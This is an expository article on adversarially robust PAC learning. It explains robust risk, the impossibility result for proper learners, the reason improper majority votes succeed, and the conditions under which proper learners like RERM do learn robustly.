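# Proper and improper learners in adversarially robust PAC learning

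## What robust learning asks for, and what makes a learner proper

Adversarially robust PAC learning is a branch of statistical learning theory. It studies how a learner can use random labelled examples to find a classifier that still gives the right label after an adversary has altered the input. Interest in the problem grew out of a flaw in image classifiers. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a school bus, and a neural network that had classified the original correctly labelled the altered version an ostrich (Gourdeau, 2023, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*). Other researchers later fooled the vision systems of self-driving cars by putting small stickers on real traffic signs.

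Theorists want to know how many examples and how much computation it takes to learn a robust classifier, and what kind of learner can find one. A learner can always succeed by picking a good hypothesis from a fixed class when there is no adversary. Surprisingly, this sometimes fails against an adversary, no matter how much data the learner has, even though a vote among several hypotheses from the same class succeeds.

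### Ordinary PAC learning

Leslie Valiant introduced the probably approximately correct (PAC) model in 1984. An unknown distribution D generates pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label, 0 or 1. The learner receives a sample of m independent pairs and returns a classifier h, a function from inputs to labels. The error of h is the probability that h(x) ≠ y on a fresh pair from D. The learner also has a hypothesis class H, a set of classifiers that serves as the benchmark.

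The basic version of PAC learning assumes that some hypothesis in H has error zero. H is PAC learnable if there is a learner that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, needs only a finite number of examples to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier of error at most ε. That number may depend on ε and δ but not on D. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David explain in *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), the definition needs δ because the sample may, by bad luck, consist of a single input repeated, and it needs ε because even a typical finite sample misses some fine detail of D.

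Thresholds on a line are a simple example. The inputs are real numbers, and the hypothesis h_a gives label 1 to every x below a and label 0 to the rest. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks a hypothesis in H with the fewest mistakes on the sample, which here can be any threshold between the largest sampled input with label 1 and the smallest with label 0. Suppose the true threshold is t, and consider two stretches of the line, one just left of t and one just right, each with probability ε. If the sample has a point in each stretch, ERM's threshold lies in one of them and its error is at most ε. A sample of m points has none in a given stretch with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), so the probability that at least one stretch is empty is at most 2e^(−εm). This bound falls to δ when m reaches ln(2/δ)/ε. For 5% error with 99% confidence, 106 examples are enough, whatever D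 is.

How hard a class H is to learn depends on its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, rather than on the number of hypotheses, which is infinite even for thresholds. H *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every possible labelling of the set, some hypothesis in H produces it, and the VC dimension d is the size of the largest set H shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point but no two points, because no threshold labels the left point 0 and the right point 1, so d = 1. Intervals on the line have d = 2, and axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have d = 4.

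If H shatters a set of 2m inputs, then m examples from that set give no information about the labels of the other inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use this to prove that for any learner given m examples, there is a distribution on which some hypothesis in H has zero error, yet the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A class of infinite VC dimension is therefore not learnable.

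Every class of finite VC dimension is learnable, and ERM learns it. The reason is *uniform convergence*: on a large enough sample, with high probability, the sample error of every hypothesis in H is close to its true error, for all of them at once. Say the two are within ε/2 of each other. Let h be ERM's choice and g the best hypothesis in H. Then

true error of h ≤ sample error of h + ε/2 ≤ sample error of g + ε/2 ≤ true error of g + ε.

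The middle step holds because ERM minimises sample error. Finite VC dimension gives uniform convergence because a class of dimension d can label m inputs in at most (em/d)^d ways once m exceeds d + 1. This bound is polynomial in m, while there are 2^m possible labellings, so there are few chances for a hypothesis to have a misleading sample error. Uniform convergence requires a sample size of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². When H contains a perfect hypothesis, order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε is enough for learning.

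ERM always returns a member of H, so in ordinary PAC learning, a learner restricted to H can learn H whenever any learner can. Allowing predictors outside H helps only a little. As Gourdeau notes, Hanneke showed in 2016 that a majority vote removes a factor of log(1/ε) from the sample complexity bound, and no larger improvement is possible.

### The adversary and the robust risk

The adversary enters through a perturbation map U, which gives for each input x a non-empty set U(x) of inputs that may replace it at test time. For images the usual choice is every z whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most some small radius r. The learner knows U. At test time D generates a pair (x, y), the adversary picks any z in U(x), and the classifier has to give z the label y. To count failures, let

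ℓ_h(x, y) = 1 if h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x), and 0 otherwise.

The robust risk of h is the probability of such a failure:

R_U(h) = Pr( h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ) = E( ℓ_h(x, y) ).

If U(x) contains only x itself, this is the ordinary error, so ordinary PAC learning is a special case.

The definition requires the classifier's prediction at z to match the label of the original input, even if the true label of z is different. Gourdeau studies the alternative, in which the classifier fails if it disagrees with the true labelling function at z. The two definitions differ when the true boundary runs through U(x), because the definition used here then counts an error even for the true function. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that, under the alternative, learning guarantees that hold for every distribution are impossible in general, so results for one definition do not automatically apply to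 the other.

Robust risk can be much higher than ordinary error, even for a simple threshold classifier. Suppose half the probability is spread evenly over inputs between 0 and 1, all with label 1, and the other half evenly over inputs between 3 and 4, all with label 0. The adversary may move an input by up to 0.9. A threshold at 1.1 makes no ordinary errors, but the adversary can push any input from 0.2 to 1 across it. Those inputs make up four fifths of the left-hand group, so the robust risk is 0.4. A threshold at 2 has robust risk zero, since the left group can reach only 1.9 and the right group only 2.1. Ordinary ERM could return either threshold, because both classify every sample from this distribution perfectly.

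The natural repair is robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), which counts robust errors instead of ordinary ones:

RERM picks an h in H that minimises (1/m) · ( ℓ_h(x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ_h(x_m, y_m) ).

In the example, RERM must place its threshold more than 0.9 above every sampled input with label 1 and at least 0.9 below every sampled input with label 0. The argument with the two stretches still holds with each stretch moved outwards by 0.9. Learning thresholds robustly therefore requires no extra data, and the same 106 examples guarantee a robust risk of at most 5% with 99% confidence.

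If the adversary can move inputs by 1.2, the best thresholds have robust risk 0.2, although their ordinary error is still zero. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) prove in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* that enlarging the perturbation sets never lowers the best robust risk in a class. The *realizable* setting assumes that the best robust risk in H is zero, and the learner must reach robust risk at most ε. The *agnostic* setting drops this assumption, and the learner must come within ε of the best robust risk in H. In both settings, the guarantee must hold with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution that the setting allows. Realizability is a stronger assumption here than in ordinary learning, since a class may contain a classifier with zero ordinary error but none with zero robust risk.

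The training data in this setting are clean. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, stress that learning from an adversarial training set is a separate problem, studied in the literature on "malicious noise" and data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the examples before the learner sees them. RERM also uses altered training inputs, but the learner derives them itself from U.

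### Proper and improper learners

A *proper* learner always outputs a hypothesis in H, while an *improper* learner may output any classifier. Both have the same benchmark, the best robust risk in H. ERM and RERM are proper. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prefer the term "representation independent" for improper learning and remark that there is nothing improper about it.

The most common improper output is a majority vote of hypotheses from H, although for some classes the vote is still in H. For example, the majority of three thresholds is the middle threshold. A majority vote of intervals, however, may not be an interval. Take the intervals (0, 6), (0, 2) and (4, 6), each giving label 1 inside and 0 outside. Two of them give label 1 on (0, 2) and two on (4, 6), but only one does in between, so the region the vote labels 1 has two separate pieces.

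A proper learner is practical to use because it returns a single predictor from H, whereas a vote of a thousand networks requires storing all of them and running each one on every input. The predictor also keeps the form for which someone chose H, so a linear classifier, for example, is still one list of weights. Allowing outputs outside H also makes the theory harder. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that a larger output class usually needs a stronger argument that good performance on the sample carries over to new data, because the argument has to cover everything the learner might return.

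Properness also matters because adversarial training, the standard practical defence, is a proper method. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov, Schmidt and colleagues, 2017) formulates it as a problem of minimising a maximum. For each training input, the procedure searches for a perturbation that makes the network's loss large. It then adjusts the weights by gradient descent on the perturbed inputs. Danskin's theorem justifies this second step when the functions are continuously differentiable, because it shows that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss.

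Adversarial training only approximates robust empirical risk minimization (RERM). It replaces the count of errors with a smooth loss, and it searches for perturbations locally, so it can miss the worst one. Its output is still a single network of the chosen architecture, so a theorem about what proper learners cannot do would apply even if adversarial training solved RERM exactly.

Experiments give some reason to worry about this method. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, points to experiments by Schmidt and colleagues in which adversarially trained models had low robust risk on the training data but high robust risk on new data. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, cite a related effect called robust overfitting, in which further training lowers the robust loss on the sample but makes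 the model less robust on new data. These gaps show that the samples were too small for RERM-like training to be reliable on those networks, but only a proof could show that no sample would have been large enough.

### The dual VC dimension

Since improper learners combine hypotheses, their analysis needs a measure of how varied the hypotheses look from the side of the inputs. Write a class as a table, with a row for each hypothesis and a column for each input:

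| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | x₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The VC dimension d is the largest number of columns on which the rows show every pattern of 0s and 1s. Showing every pattern on two columns would take four different rows, and there are only three, so d = 1. The dual VC dimension d* is the largest number of rows on which the columns show every pattern. The eight columns show all eight patterns on the three rows, so d* = 3.

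No table with d = 1 can have a larger d* than this one. A larger d* would require four rows on which the columns show all sixteen patterns. If we label those rows 00, 01, 10 and 11, one column matches the first digits of the labels and another matches the second digits. The rows then show all four patterns on those two columns, so d is at least 2. The same argument for general d gives the bound d* ≤ 2^(d+1) − 1, which Assouad proved in 1983, and tables like the one above attain it. So d* can be exponential in d, but it is much smaller for many classes used in practice. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, notes that for linear classifiers and some neural networks the two dimensions are equal or at least polynomially related. The dual dimension matters for votes because it governs how many randomly chosen voters are needed to imitate a very large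 vote at every input at once.

### When RERM works

The proof that ERM works uses only one property of ordinary error, uniform convergence, so the same proof works for robust risk if robust risk also converges uniformly. To establish this, consider the *robust loss class*, the set of all functions ℓ_h with h in H. Its VC dimension, v, is the largest number of labelled examples on which the hypotheses in H produce every pattern of robust errors and successes. If v is finite, then with a sample of order (v + log(1/δ))/ε², the robust risk of every hypothesis on the sample is within ε of its true robust risk, with probability at least 1 − δ. The chain of inequalities above then shows that RERM succeeds in both the realizable and agnostic settings.

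Halfspaces are the classifiers that split n-dimensional space with a flat boundary. Cullina and colleagues showed that when the adversary can move inputs within a norm ball, the robust loss class of halfspaces has VC dimension n + 1, the same as the VC dimension of halfspaces without an adversary.

In ordinary learning, v equals d, because whether h errs on (x, y) depends only on h(x), and fixing the label y at most swaps 0 and 1. With an adversary, v need not be close to d, because whether h errs depends on its values throughout U(x), and a class that looks very simple at any two points can behave in complicated ways over whole regions.

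In an example from Cullina and colleagues, the inputs are the points with integer coordinates in n dimensions, and each hypothesis h_p gives label 1 to the single point p and 0 to everything else. No hypothesis gives label 1 to two points, so d = 1. Suppose the adversary can change every coordinate by at most 1. Take n inputs, all with label 0, where the i-th has −1 in place i and 1 in every other place, and consider only points p whose coordinates are 0s and 1s. The adversary can move the i-th input onto p exactly when p has a 0 in place i. We can therefore choose p to cause robust errors on any subset of the n examples and no others, so v is at least n, and n can be arbitrarily large.

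RERM can have high robust risk here. Suppose D is uniform over the n inputs and the learner has seen m of them. RERM may choose the p with 1s in the places it has seen and 0s everywhere else. That hypothesis makes no robust errors on the sample but fails on every input outside it, so its robust risk is at least 1 − m/n. The failure comes only from an unlucky choice among the hypotheses that fit the sample. A better proper learner would choose a p far from all the data and make no robust errors.

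When the robust loss class is large, the proof fails, and RERM sometimes fails too, but this does not rule out every proper learner. Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that finite VC dimension of H is not enough for proper learning, by giving a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. Improper learners can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, and the 2026 results of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri show that they can do so with a number of examples linear in d.

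## A class that no proper learner can learn robustly

A more careful proper learner can avoid RERM's failure on Cullina and colleagues' class. At the Conference on Learning Theory in 2019, Montasser and colleagues presented a class for which no amount of care is enough. Their theorem reads:

There exist a hypothesis class H of VC dimension at most 1 and a perturbation map U such that no proper learner can robustly learn H with respect to U, even in the realizable setting.

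The theorem covers every proper learner, even one that is given H and U in full, has unlimited computing time and randomizes its output. As Montasser points out, replacing the count of robust errors with a different training objective does not help either, as long as the output stays in H.

### Building the class

The construction uses N inputs x₁, …, x_N, called centres, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) note in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* that it works when the perturbation sets are balls, even on the real line. For example, if the adversary can move a real number by at most 1, then 0, 10 and 20 can serve as three centres.

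The construction has one hypothesis h_b for each string b of N bits. Labels are now +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, to distinguish them from bits. For each place i where b has a 1, h_b has a private point in U(x_i), which is not the centre and is not used by any other hypothesis. The hypothesis labels its private points −1 and every other input +1. With the three centres above, the hypothesis for 101 might have private points 0.5 and 20.5. The hypothesis for 100 would then need a different point near 0, such as 0.6.

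Every hypothesis labels the centres x₁, …, x_N as +1, so without an adversary it makes no errors on the examples (x₁, +1), …, (x_N, +1). With an adversary, h_b fails on x_i exactly when it has a private point in U(x_i), which is when b has a 1 in place i. Since there is a hypothesis for every string b, every pattern of robust errors on the N examples occurs. The robust loss class therefore shatters these examples, and its VC dimension is at least N.

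The hypothesis class itself has VC dimension at most 1. To shatter two inputs p and q, the class would need one hypothesis that gives −1 to both and another that gives −1 to p and +1 to q, so at least two hypotheses would give −1 to p. But only private points get −1, and each gets it from a single hypothesis, its owner.

Cullina and colleagues' class has a similar gap between the two dimensions. This gap alone does not rule out proper learning, because the hypothesis for the string 00…0 has no private points, so a learner that always returns it never makes a robust error on these examples. To make the class hard for proper learners, Montasser and colleagues remove that hypothesis and most of the others, leaving only those that fail on exactly a third of the centres.

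### Three centres and one example

The smallest case has three centres and the three hypotheses whose strings contain a single 1. Call them h₁, h₂ and h₃, where h_i has its one private point in U(x_i). The distribution D is uniform over two of the three centres, always with the label +1, and the learner sees one example. A hypothesis has robust risk 1/2 if D includes the centre on which it fails, and 0 otherwise:

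| D is uniform over | risk of h₁ | risk of h₂ | risk of h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each row contains a zero, so all three distributions are realizable. Suppose the example is x₁. A sensible learner rejects h₁, which fails on x₁. The other centre in D is x₂ or x₃, and the learner cannot tell which from the example. If the two are equally likely, then h₂ and h₃ each have risk 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, so the expected risk is 1/4 whichever of them the learner picks. The same reasoning applies if the example is x₂ or x₃.

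A tie-breaking rule can move this risk from one distribution to another, but it cannot lower the average. A learner that outputs h₂ for x₁, h₃ for x₂ and h₁ for x₃ has expected risk 1/4 in every row of the table. A learner that picks the lowest-numbered hypothesis that fits has expected risks of 1/2, 1/4 and 0 in the three rows, which also average 1/4.

More data would solve this small problem. Two different centres in the sample identify D, and the probability that all n examples show the same centre is 2^(1−n). The construction needs more centres to make a proper learner fail on larger samples.

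### The general lower bound

For a sample of size m, take 3m centres and let H_m contain only the hypotheses whose strings have exactly m ones. Each hypothesis in H_m is robustly correct on 2m centres and fails on the other m. For every set T of 2m centres, let D_T be the uniform distribution over T with all labels +1. Each D_T is realizable, because the hypothesis that fails exactly on the centres outside T has robust risk zero under D_T.

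Suppose a proper learner returns a hypothesis that fails on the set B, which has m centres. Its robust risk under D_T is the share of T that lies in B:

R_U = |B ∩ T| / 2m.

Choose T at random, with all sets of 2m centres equally likely, and draw m examples from D_T. Say that j different centres appear in the sample, where j is at most m. All the sets T that contain these j centres were equally likely to produce this sample. So the remaining 2m − j members of T are a random selection from the 3m − j unseen centres, and each unseen centre belongs to T with probability

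(2m − j) / (3m − j) ≥ 1/2.

The inequality holds because j ≤ m. The centres in the sample are certain to belong to T, so including any of them in B only raises the expected number of members of B in T. That number is therefore at least m/2 for every choice of B, and the expected robust risk is at least (m/2)/(2m) = 1/4. This risk is averaged over all the sets T, so for any learner at least one T gives an expected risk of 1/4 or more.

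An average of 1/4 could in principle come from rare disasters, whereas PAC learning allows a learner to fail with probability δ. Let p be the probability, over samples from this D_T, that the risk exceeds 1/8. The risk is at most 1 in those cases and at most 1/8 in the rest, so

1/4 ≤ p · 1 + (1 − p) · 1/8,

which gives p ≥ 1/7. The bound is not tight. A member of H_m fails on m centres and T has 2m, so its risk never exceeds 1/2, and putting 1/2 in place of 1 in the calculation raises the bound on p to 1/3.

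Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's lower bound for ordinary learning has the same constants, 1/8 and 1/7, and its proof also averages over a family of distributions. In that proof the learner does not know the labels of the unseen inputs, which is a problem for proper and improper learners alike. Here the correct label is always +1, even on unseen centres. The difficulty for a proper learner is that every hypothesis in H_m must fail somewhere, and a sample of size m is too small to identify the m centres that D leaves out.

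### Defeating every sample size at once

The theorem needs one class that is hard at every sample size, and no single H_m is, because a large enough sample makes it learnable. H_m has fewer than 8^m hypotheses, and each hypothesis with robust risk above ε has probability at most e^(−εn) of making no robust errors on n examples. So (m ln 8 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for RERM to rule out every such hypothesis with probability at least 1 − δ.

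Montasser and colleagues build such a class from infinitely many blocks of centres. Block m has 3m centres and its own copy of H_m, and no two perturbation sets overlap. The class H is the union of all the H_m. They also make each hypothesis in H_m give −1 to the centres of all the other blocks. Its robust risk is then 1 on any distribution over another block's centres, so a proper learner gains nothing by choosing a hypothesis from outside the block its data come from. Without this change, the union would be easy to learn, since a hypothesis from block 5, for example, has no private points in block 8 and would be robustly correct on all of it.

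The VC dimension is still at most 1. A private point still gets −1 from its owner alone, so H cannot shatter any pair that includes one. Two centres in the same block always get the same label as each other. If they are in different blocks, no hypothesis gives +1 to both. All other inputs always get +1. (The published proof checks six kinds of pair and leaves out a centre with a private point from its own block, but the argument about owners covers it.)

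For any proper learner for H and any sample size m, block m supplies a realizable distribution on which the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Therefore, no finite number of examples is enough for a proper learner to robustly learn H with ε = 1/8 and δ = 0.1.

The hard distribution changes as m grows. For any one realizable distribution, a proper learner eventually succeeds. H is countable, so the learner can go through a fixed list of its members and return the first that makes no robust errors on the sample. Only finitely many members come before the first with zero robust risk, and enough data will rule them all out. PAC learning requires a sample size, chosen in advance, that works for every realizable distribution, and the theorem shows that no proper learner has one.

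### Why a vote succeeds

Every hypothesis in H_m fails near some centres, but no two fail at the same point. For any three different hypotheses from H_m, at most one outputs −1 at any given point in the perturbation sets of block m, so their majority vote outputs +1 there. The majority vote therefore has robust risk zero under every D_T in the block.

In the three-centre case, the voters are h₁, h₂ and h₃. After seeing x₁, a proper learner has to reject h₁ and guess between the other two. An improper learner can include h₁ in the vote even though it fails on the only example in the sample, because h₂ and h₃ outvote it at its private point. In the full class H, the voters must come from the same block as the data, since hypotheses from other blocks label its centres −1, and a single example identifies that block.

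Within block m, the vote is the same as the hypothesis for the string 00…0, which the construction removed. If H contained that hypothesis for each block, its VC dimension would still be at most 1, and a proper learner could succeed on every distribution D_T with a single example. So a larger class can be easier to learn properly, because the learner has more outputs to choose from.

Improper learners can also learn this class from few examples on other realizable distributions. Since d is at most 1, Hanneke and Shaeiri's general bound implies that order (1 + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough on any such distribution. The reason is similar to the one in this example. Montasser proved that, for any class of finite VC dimension and a typical test example, each perturbation causes errors in only a small fraction of the RERM outputs from different large samples, even when every individual output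 has high robust risk.

Ashtiani and colleagues study what information a proper learner would need to succeed. They give the learner an oracle that returns, for each h in H, the exact probability that D produces an input x with h(z) ≠ h(x) for some z in U(x). In the realizable setting, the learner can discard every hypothesis for which this probability is positive and return any remaining one that fits the labelled sample. It then needs only about as many labelled examples as in ordinary learning. In the three-centre case, this probability is zero only for the perfect hypothesis. Extra unlabelled data cannot replace the oracle here, because every label is +1 and an unlabelled centre is as informative as a labelled one.

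### The agnostic setting

An agnostic learner must also succeed on realizable distributions, including every D_T. The best risk on each D_T is zero, so the learner would need risk at most ε. The lower bound rules this out for proper learners when ε = 1/8 and δ < 1/7.

A common way to make agnostic learning easier is to allow a multiple of the best risk, so that the learner only needs

R_U(output) ≤ c · (best robust risk in H) + ε

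for some constant c. This does not help here. When the best risk is zero, the right-hand side is ε, whether c is 2 or 1,000.

The oracle is less useful in this setting too. Ashtiani and colleagues give an example with seven inputs, two hypotheses and two distributions. Under both distributions, each hypothesis has ordinary error 1/3, and the oracle returns 1/3 for each. But the two kinds of failure overlap by different amounts. Under one distribution they coincide completely for the first hypothesis, giving it robust risk 1/3, and only partly for the second, giving it 1/2. Under the other distribution the two robust risks are swapped. A learner given only the ordinary errors and the oracle's answers therefore cannot tell which hypothesis is better. The example shows only that these two quantities are not enough to find the best hypothesis. Proper learning is still possible here, because a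 learner could estimate the probabilities of the seven inputs from data.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem shows that such classes exist, but the one in the proof is highly artificial. To make proper learners fail with 10 examples, the construction uses 30 centres, about 30 million hypotheses and about 10 million private points in each perturbation set. If perturbation sets contain at most k points, only the smaller blocks fit, and Montasser and colleagues conclude only that proper learners sometimes need a number of examples that grows with log k.

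The hypotheses also fail only at isolated points, which a random perturbation would almost never hit. But proper learning can fail even when a few bad perturbations do not count. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) proved this in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, using a loss that counts an example as a failure only when the classifier mislabels more than a fraction ρ of its perturbations. For every 0 ≤ ρ < 1, there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under this loss, with the same constants 1/8 and 1/7. The perturbation sets are ordinary balls, with all perturbations in a ball equally likely.

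Their construction replaces the private points with small private regions and sets aside in each ball a shared region, with probability exactly ρ, that every hypothesis mislabels. Each hypothesis is then already at the limit on every centre, so even a tiny private region pushes it over the limit. The impossibility therefore does not depend on isolated points, although these hypotheses are no more natural than the original ones.

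Montasser and colleagues left open whether the gap between proper and improper learning occurs for specific classes, such as the functions that a given neural network architecture can represent, possibly with bounded weights. Without an answer, the theorem cannot explain why adversarially trained networks are less robust on new data than on their training data. It shows only that such a gap need not close with more data. Ashtiani and colleagues believe that most natural classes avoid the problem, and give linear classifiers with norm-ball perturbations as an example.

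## Conditions under which proper learners succeed

Linear classifiers avoid the impossibility theorem because their robust loss class has small VC dimension. Whenever a robust loss class has finite VC dimension v, RERM succeeds in both the realizable and agnostic settings, and it needs only order (v log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting. The hard part is bounding v for a given H and U.

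### Halfspaces under norm balls

A halfspace classifier in n dimensions has a weight vector a and a number b. It gives x the label +1 if a·x > b and −1 if a·x < b. Suppose the adversary can add to x any vector z from a norm ball, and let A be the largest value of a·z over the ball, which is the most the adversary can change a·x. For a Euclidean ball of radius r, A is r times the length of a. If the adversary can instead change each coordinate by up to r, A is r times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Counting points on the boundary as errors, the classifier is robustly correct on (x, y) exactly when

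y(a·x − b) > A.

Multiplying a and b by the same positive number leaves the classifier unchanged and multiplies A by that number, so we can always scale them to make A = 1. The classifier is then robustly correct when s > 1, where s = y(a·x − b).

Cullina and colleagues use the fact that s is linear in a and b, which together contain n + 1 numbers. Take N examples, with N greater than n + 1. As a and b vary, the lists (s₁, …, s_N) stay inside a subspace of dimension at most n + 1, so there are coefficients w₁, …, w_N, not all zero, for which

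w₁s₁ + … + w_N s_N = 0

for every halfspace. If the coefficients have a negative sum, reverse all their signs. At least one of them is then positive.

Suppose some halfspace is robustly correct on exactly the examples with positive coefficients. Then w_i(s_i − 1) is positive for those examples and at least zero for the others, so the sum of these terms is positive. But the sum also equals 0 − (w₁ + … + w_N), which is at most zero. So no halfspace can produce this pattern of errors, and the robust loss class cannot shatter N examples. Constant classifiers add no new patterns, because on a finite sample they act like halfspaces with very distant boundaries. The class can shatter n + 1 suitable points if they are far enough apart, so v = n + 1.

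RERM learns halfspaces robustly from order (n log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting and order (n + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting. Neither bound depends on the radius of the ball, so a larger radius can raise the best robust risk but does not increase the number of examples needed to get within ε of it. Cullina and colleagues note that RERM cannot be implemented efficiently because it counts errors rather than using a smooth loss.

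The same proof works for any closed, convex set of moves that is symmetric about zero, even an unbounded one. For example, if the adversary can change the first coordinate without limit, every classifier that gives this coordinate any weight fails on every example. The remaining classifiers ignore it, so v falls from n + 1 to n. A stronger adversary can therefore make the robust loss class simpler, although the best robust risk may be much worse.

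For other classes it may be easier to bound v in two parts. If U(x) contains x, a hypothesis h makes a robust error on (x, y) when h(x) ≠ y or when h gives some point of U(x) a different label from x. The second event does not depend on y. For each h, the inputs where it happens form a set, and Ashtiani and colleagues call the family of these sets the margin class. If the VC dimensions of H and its margin class are finite and sum to D, a proper learner succeeds in the agnostic setting with order (D log D + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. For thresholds on a line and an adversary who can move inputs by up to r, each set in the margin class is an interval of length 2r around the threshold. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 and these intervals have VC dimension 2, so D = 3.

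### Finite perturbation sets

If every U(x) has at most k points, v is finite for any class of finite VC dimension. To see why, suppose the robust loss class shatters M examples. Together they have at most kM perturbations, which H can label in at most (ekM/d)^d ways. These labels determine which robust errors a hypothesis makes, so there are no more error patterns than labellings. Shattering requires all 2^M patterns, and therefore

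2^M ≤ (ekM/d)^d.

Because the left side grows much faster with M than the right, solving for M gives an upper bound, M ≤ d(2 log₂ k + 3.1). An adversary with a million options for each input can raise the dimension from d to at most 43d. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022), which studies learners that compete with the best hypothesis under a larger perturbation map, uses the same count to get a slightly weaker bound of order d log(dk).

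*Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) gave a sample bound of order (d k log k + log(1/δ))/ε². In 2019 Montasser and colleagues reduced the dependence on k to roughly log k, but their learner was improper, and they did not know whether a proper one could match it. RERM, which is proper, can match it because v is of order d log k. *Advances in Robust Statistical Learning Theory* (Attias, 2024) proves this bound on v, which comes from the 2022 journal version of the 2018 paper. RERM therefore needs order (d log k · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting and (d log k + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting.

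Attias points out that the 2018 bound was for a stricter loss, the largest fraction of a vote's members that are wrong at any one perturbation. This loss can be almost 1/2 even when the vote is robustly correct. It is still unknown whether order d log k/ε² examples are enough for this loss.

Proper learners cannot always avoid the factor log k. They still fail on block m of the impossibility construction if each U(x_i) contains only the centre and the private points near it. There is one private point for each hypothesis in H_m that fails on x_i, and a third of the hypotheses do. Since H_m has fewer than 8^m members, k is less than 8^m, and so m is greater than (log₂ k)/3. No proper learner succeeds on this block with m examples when ε = 1/8 and δ < 1/7, so a proper learner needs more than (log₂ k)/3 examples, even though d is at most 1. Montasser's improper bagging algorithm from 2026 has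 a sample bound that does not depend on k.

The perturbation sets of digital images are always finite, so some proper learner can always succeed on them with enough data. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and if the adversary can change each by up to 8 levels, k can be as large as 17^3072. In that case, log₂ k is about 12,600 and the bound on v is about 25,000d. Because log k grows in proportion to the number of colour values, the guarantee is weak for large images, especially when H is a class of neural networks and d is also large.

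### Convex classes of real-valued functions

When the predictions are numbers, a learner can average hypotheses instead of taking a vote. The average is still in the class if the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Linear functions with a bound on the length of the weight vector form a convex class, since averaging two such functions averages their weights. The functions that a neural network of fixed architecture can compute generally do not, because the average output of two networks may require a larger network.

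Attias and Hanneke (2022) proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions* that a proper learner can robustly learn every convex class of finite fat-shattering dimension, for any perturbation map U. Labels and predictions lie between 0 and 1, and the robust loss of h on (x, y) is the largest value of |h(z) − y|^p over z in U(x), for a fixed p ≥ 1. The fat-shattering dimension is the counterpart of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. A class shatters a set of points at scale γ if each point can be given a reference value such that, for every choice of "above" or "below" at each point, some function in the class is at least γ above the reference value at every point marked "above" and at least γ below it at every point marked "below".

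The learner starts with a function h* in H that minimises the average robust loss on the sample. It uses the robust loss of h* on each example as that example's target. It then trains many functions on small subsets of the sample, giving more weight in each round to perturbations on which earlier functions missed the target. By the end, at every perturbation of every training example, all but about an ε fraction of the functions are within about ε of the target. The learner outputs the average of these functions.

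Convexity enters this argument twice. Because the loss is convex, the average prediction has a loss no greater than the average loss of the functions:

|average of h_i(z) − y|^p ≤ average of |h_i(z) − y|^p.

The right-hand side is close to the target because few functions miss the target and no loss exceeds 1. Since the class H is convex, it contains the averaged function, so the learner is proper. The guarantee for new data comes from sample compression rather than uniform convergence, because a small part of the sample determines the output.

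A binary class with two or more members cannot be convex, because where two members disagree, their average is 1/2, which is not a label. Rounding the average to the nearest label gives the majority vote, which may lie outside H. In the impossibility construction, with labels written as 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, the average of all the hypotheses in H_m for m = 10 is within one 30-millionth of the correct value at every perturbation, because no two hypotheses fail at the same point. Its loss is therefore almost zero on every D_T. A learner for the convex hull of H_m, the class of all such averages, may output this function, but a proper learner for H_m may not.

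The theorem covers the agnostic setting. Let F be the fat-shattering dimension at a scale proportional to ε/p, and F* the dual dimension at the same scale, which swaps the roles of functions and inputs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner needs order

F³F*/ε⁵ + log(1/δ)/ε²

examples. F* can be exponential in the fat-shattering dimension, so this can be a very large number. Attias and Hanneke reduce the first term to FF*/ε² by taking a median of the functions in place of an average. A median is accurate if a little more than half the functions are, so each function can be much less reliable and needs fewer examples. But a median of functions from a convex class can fall outside it. On the interval from 0 to 1, the functions x, 1 − x and 1 are all linear. Their average is the constant 2/3, while their median is the larger of x and 1 − x, which has a kink at 1/2. The faster learner is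 therefore improper in general, even for a convex class.

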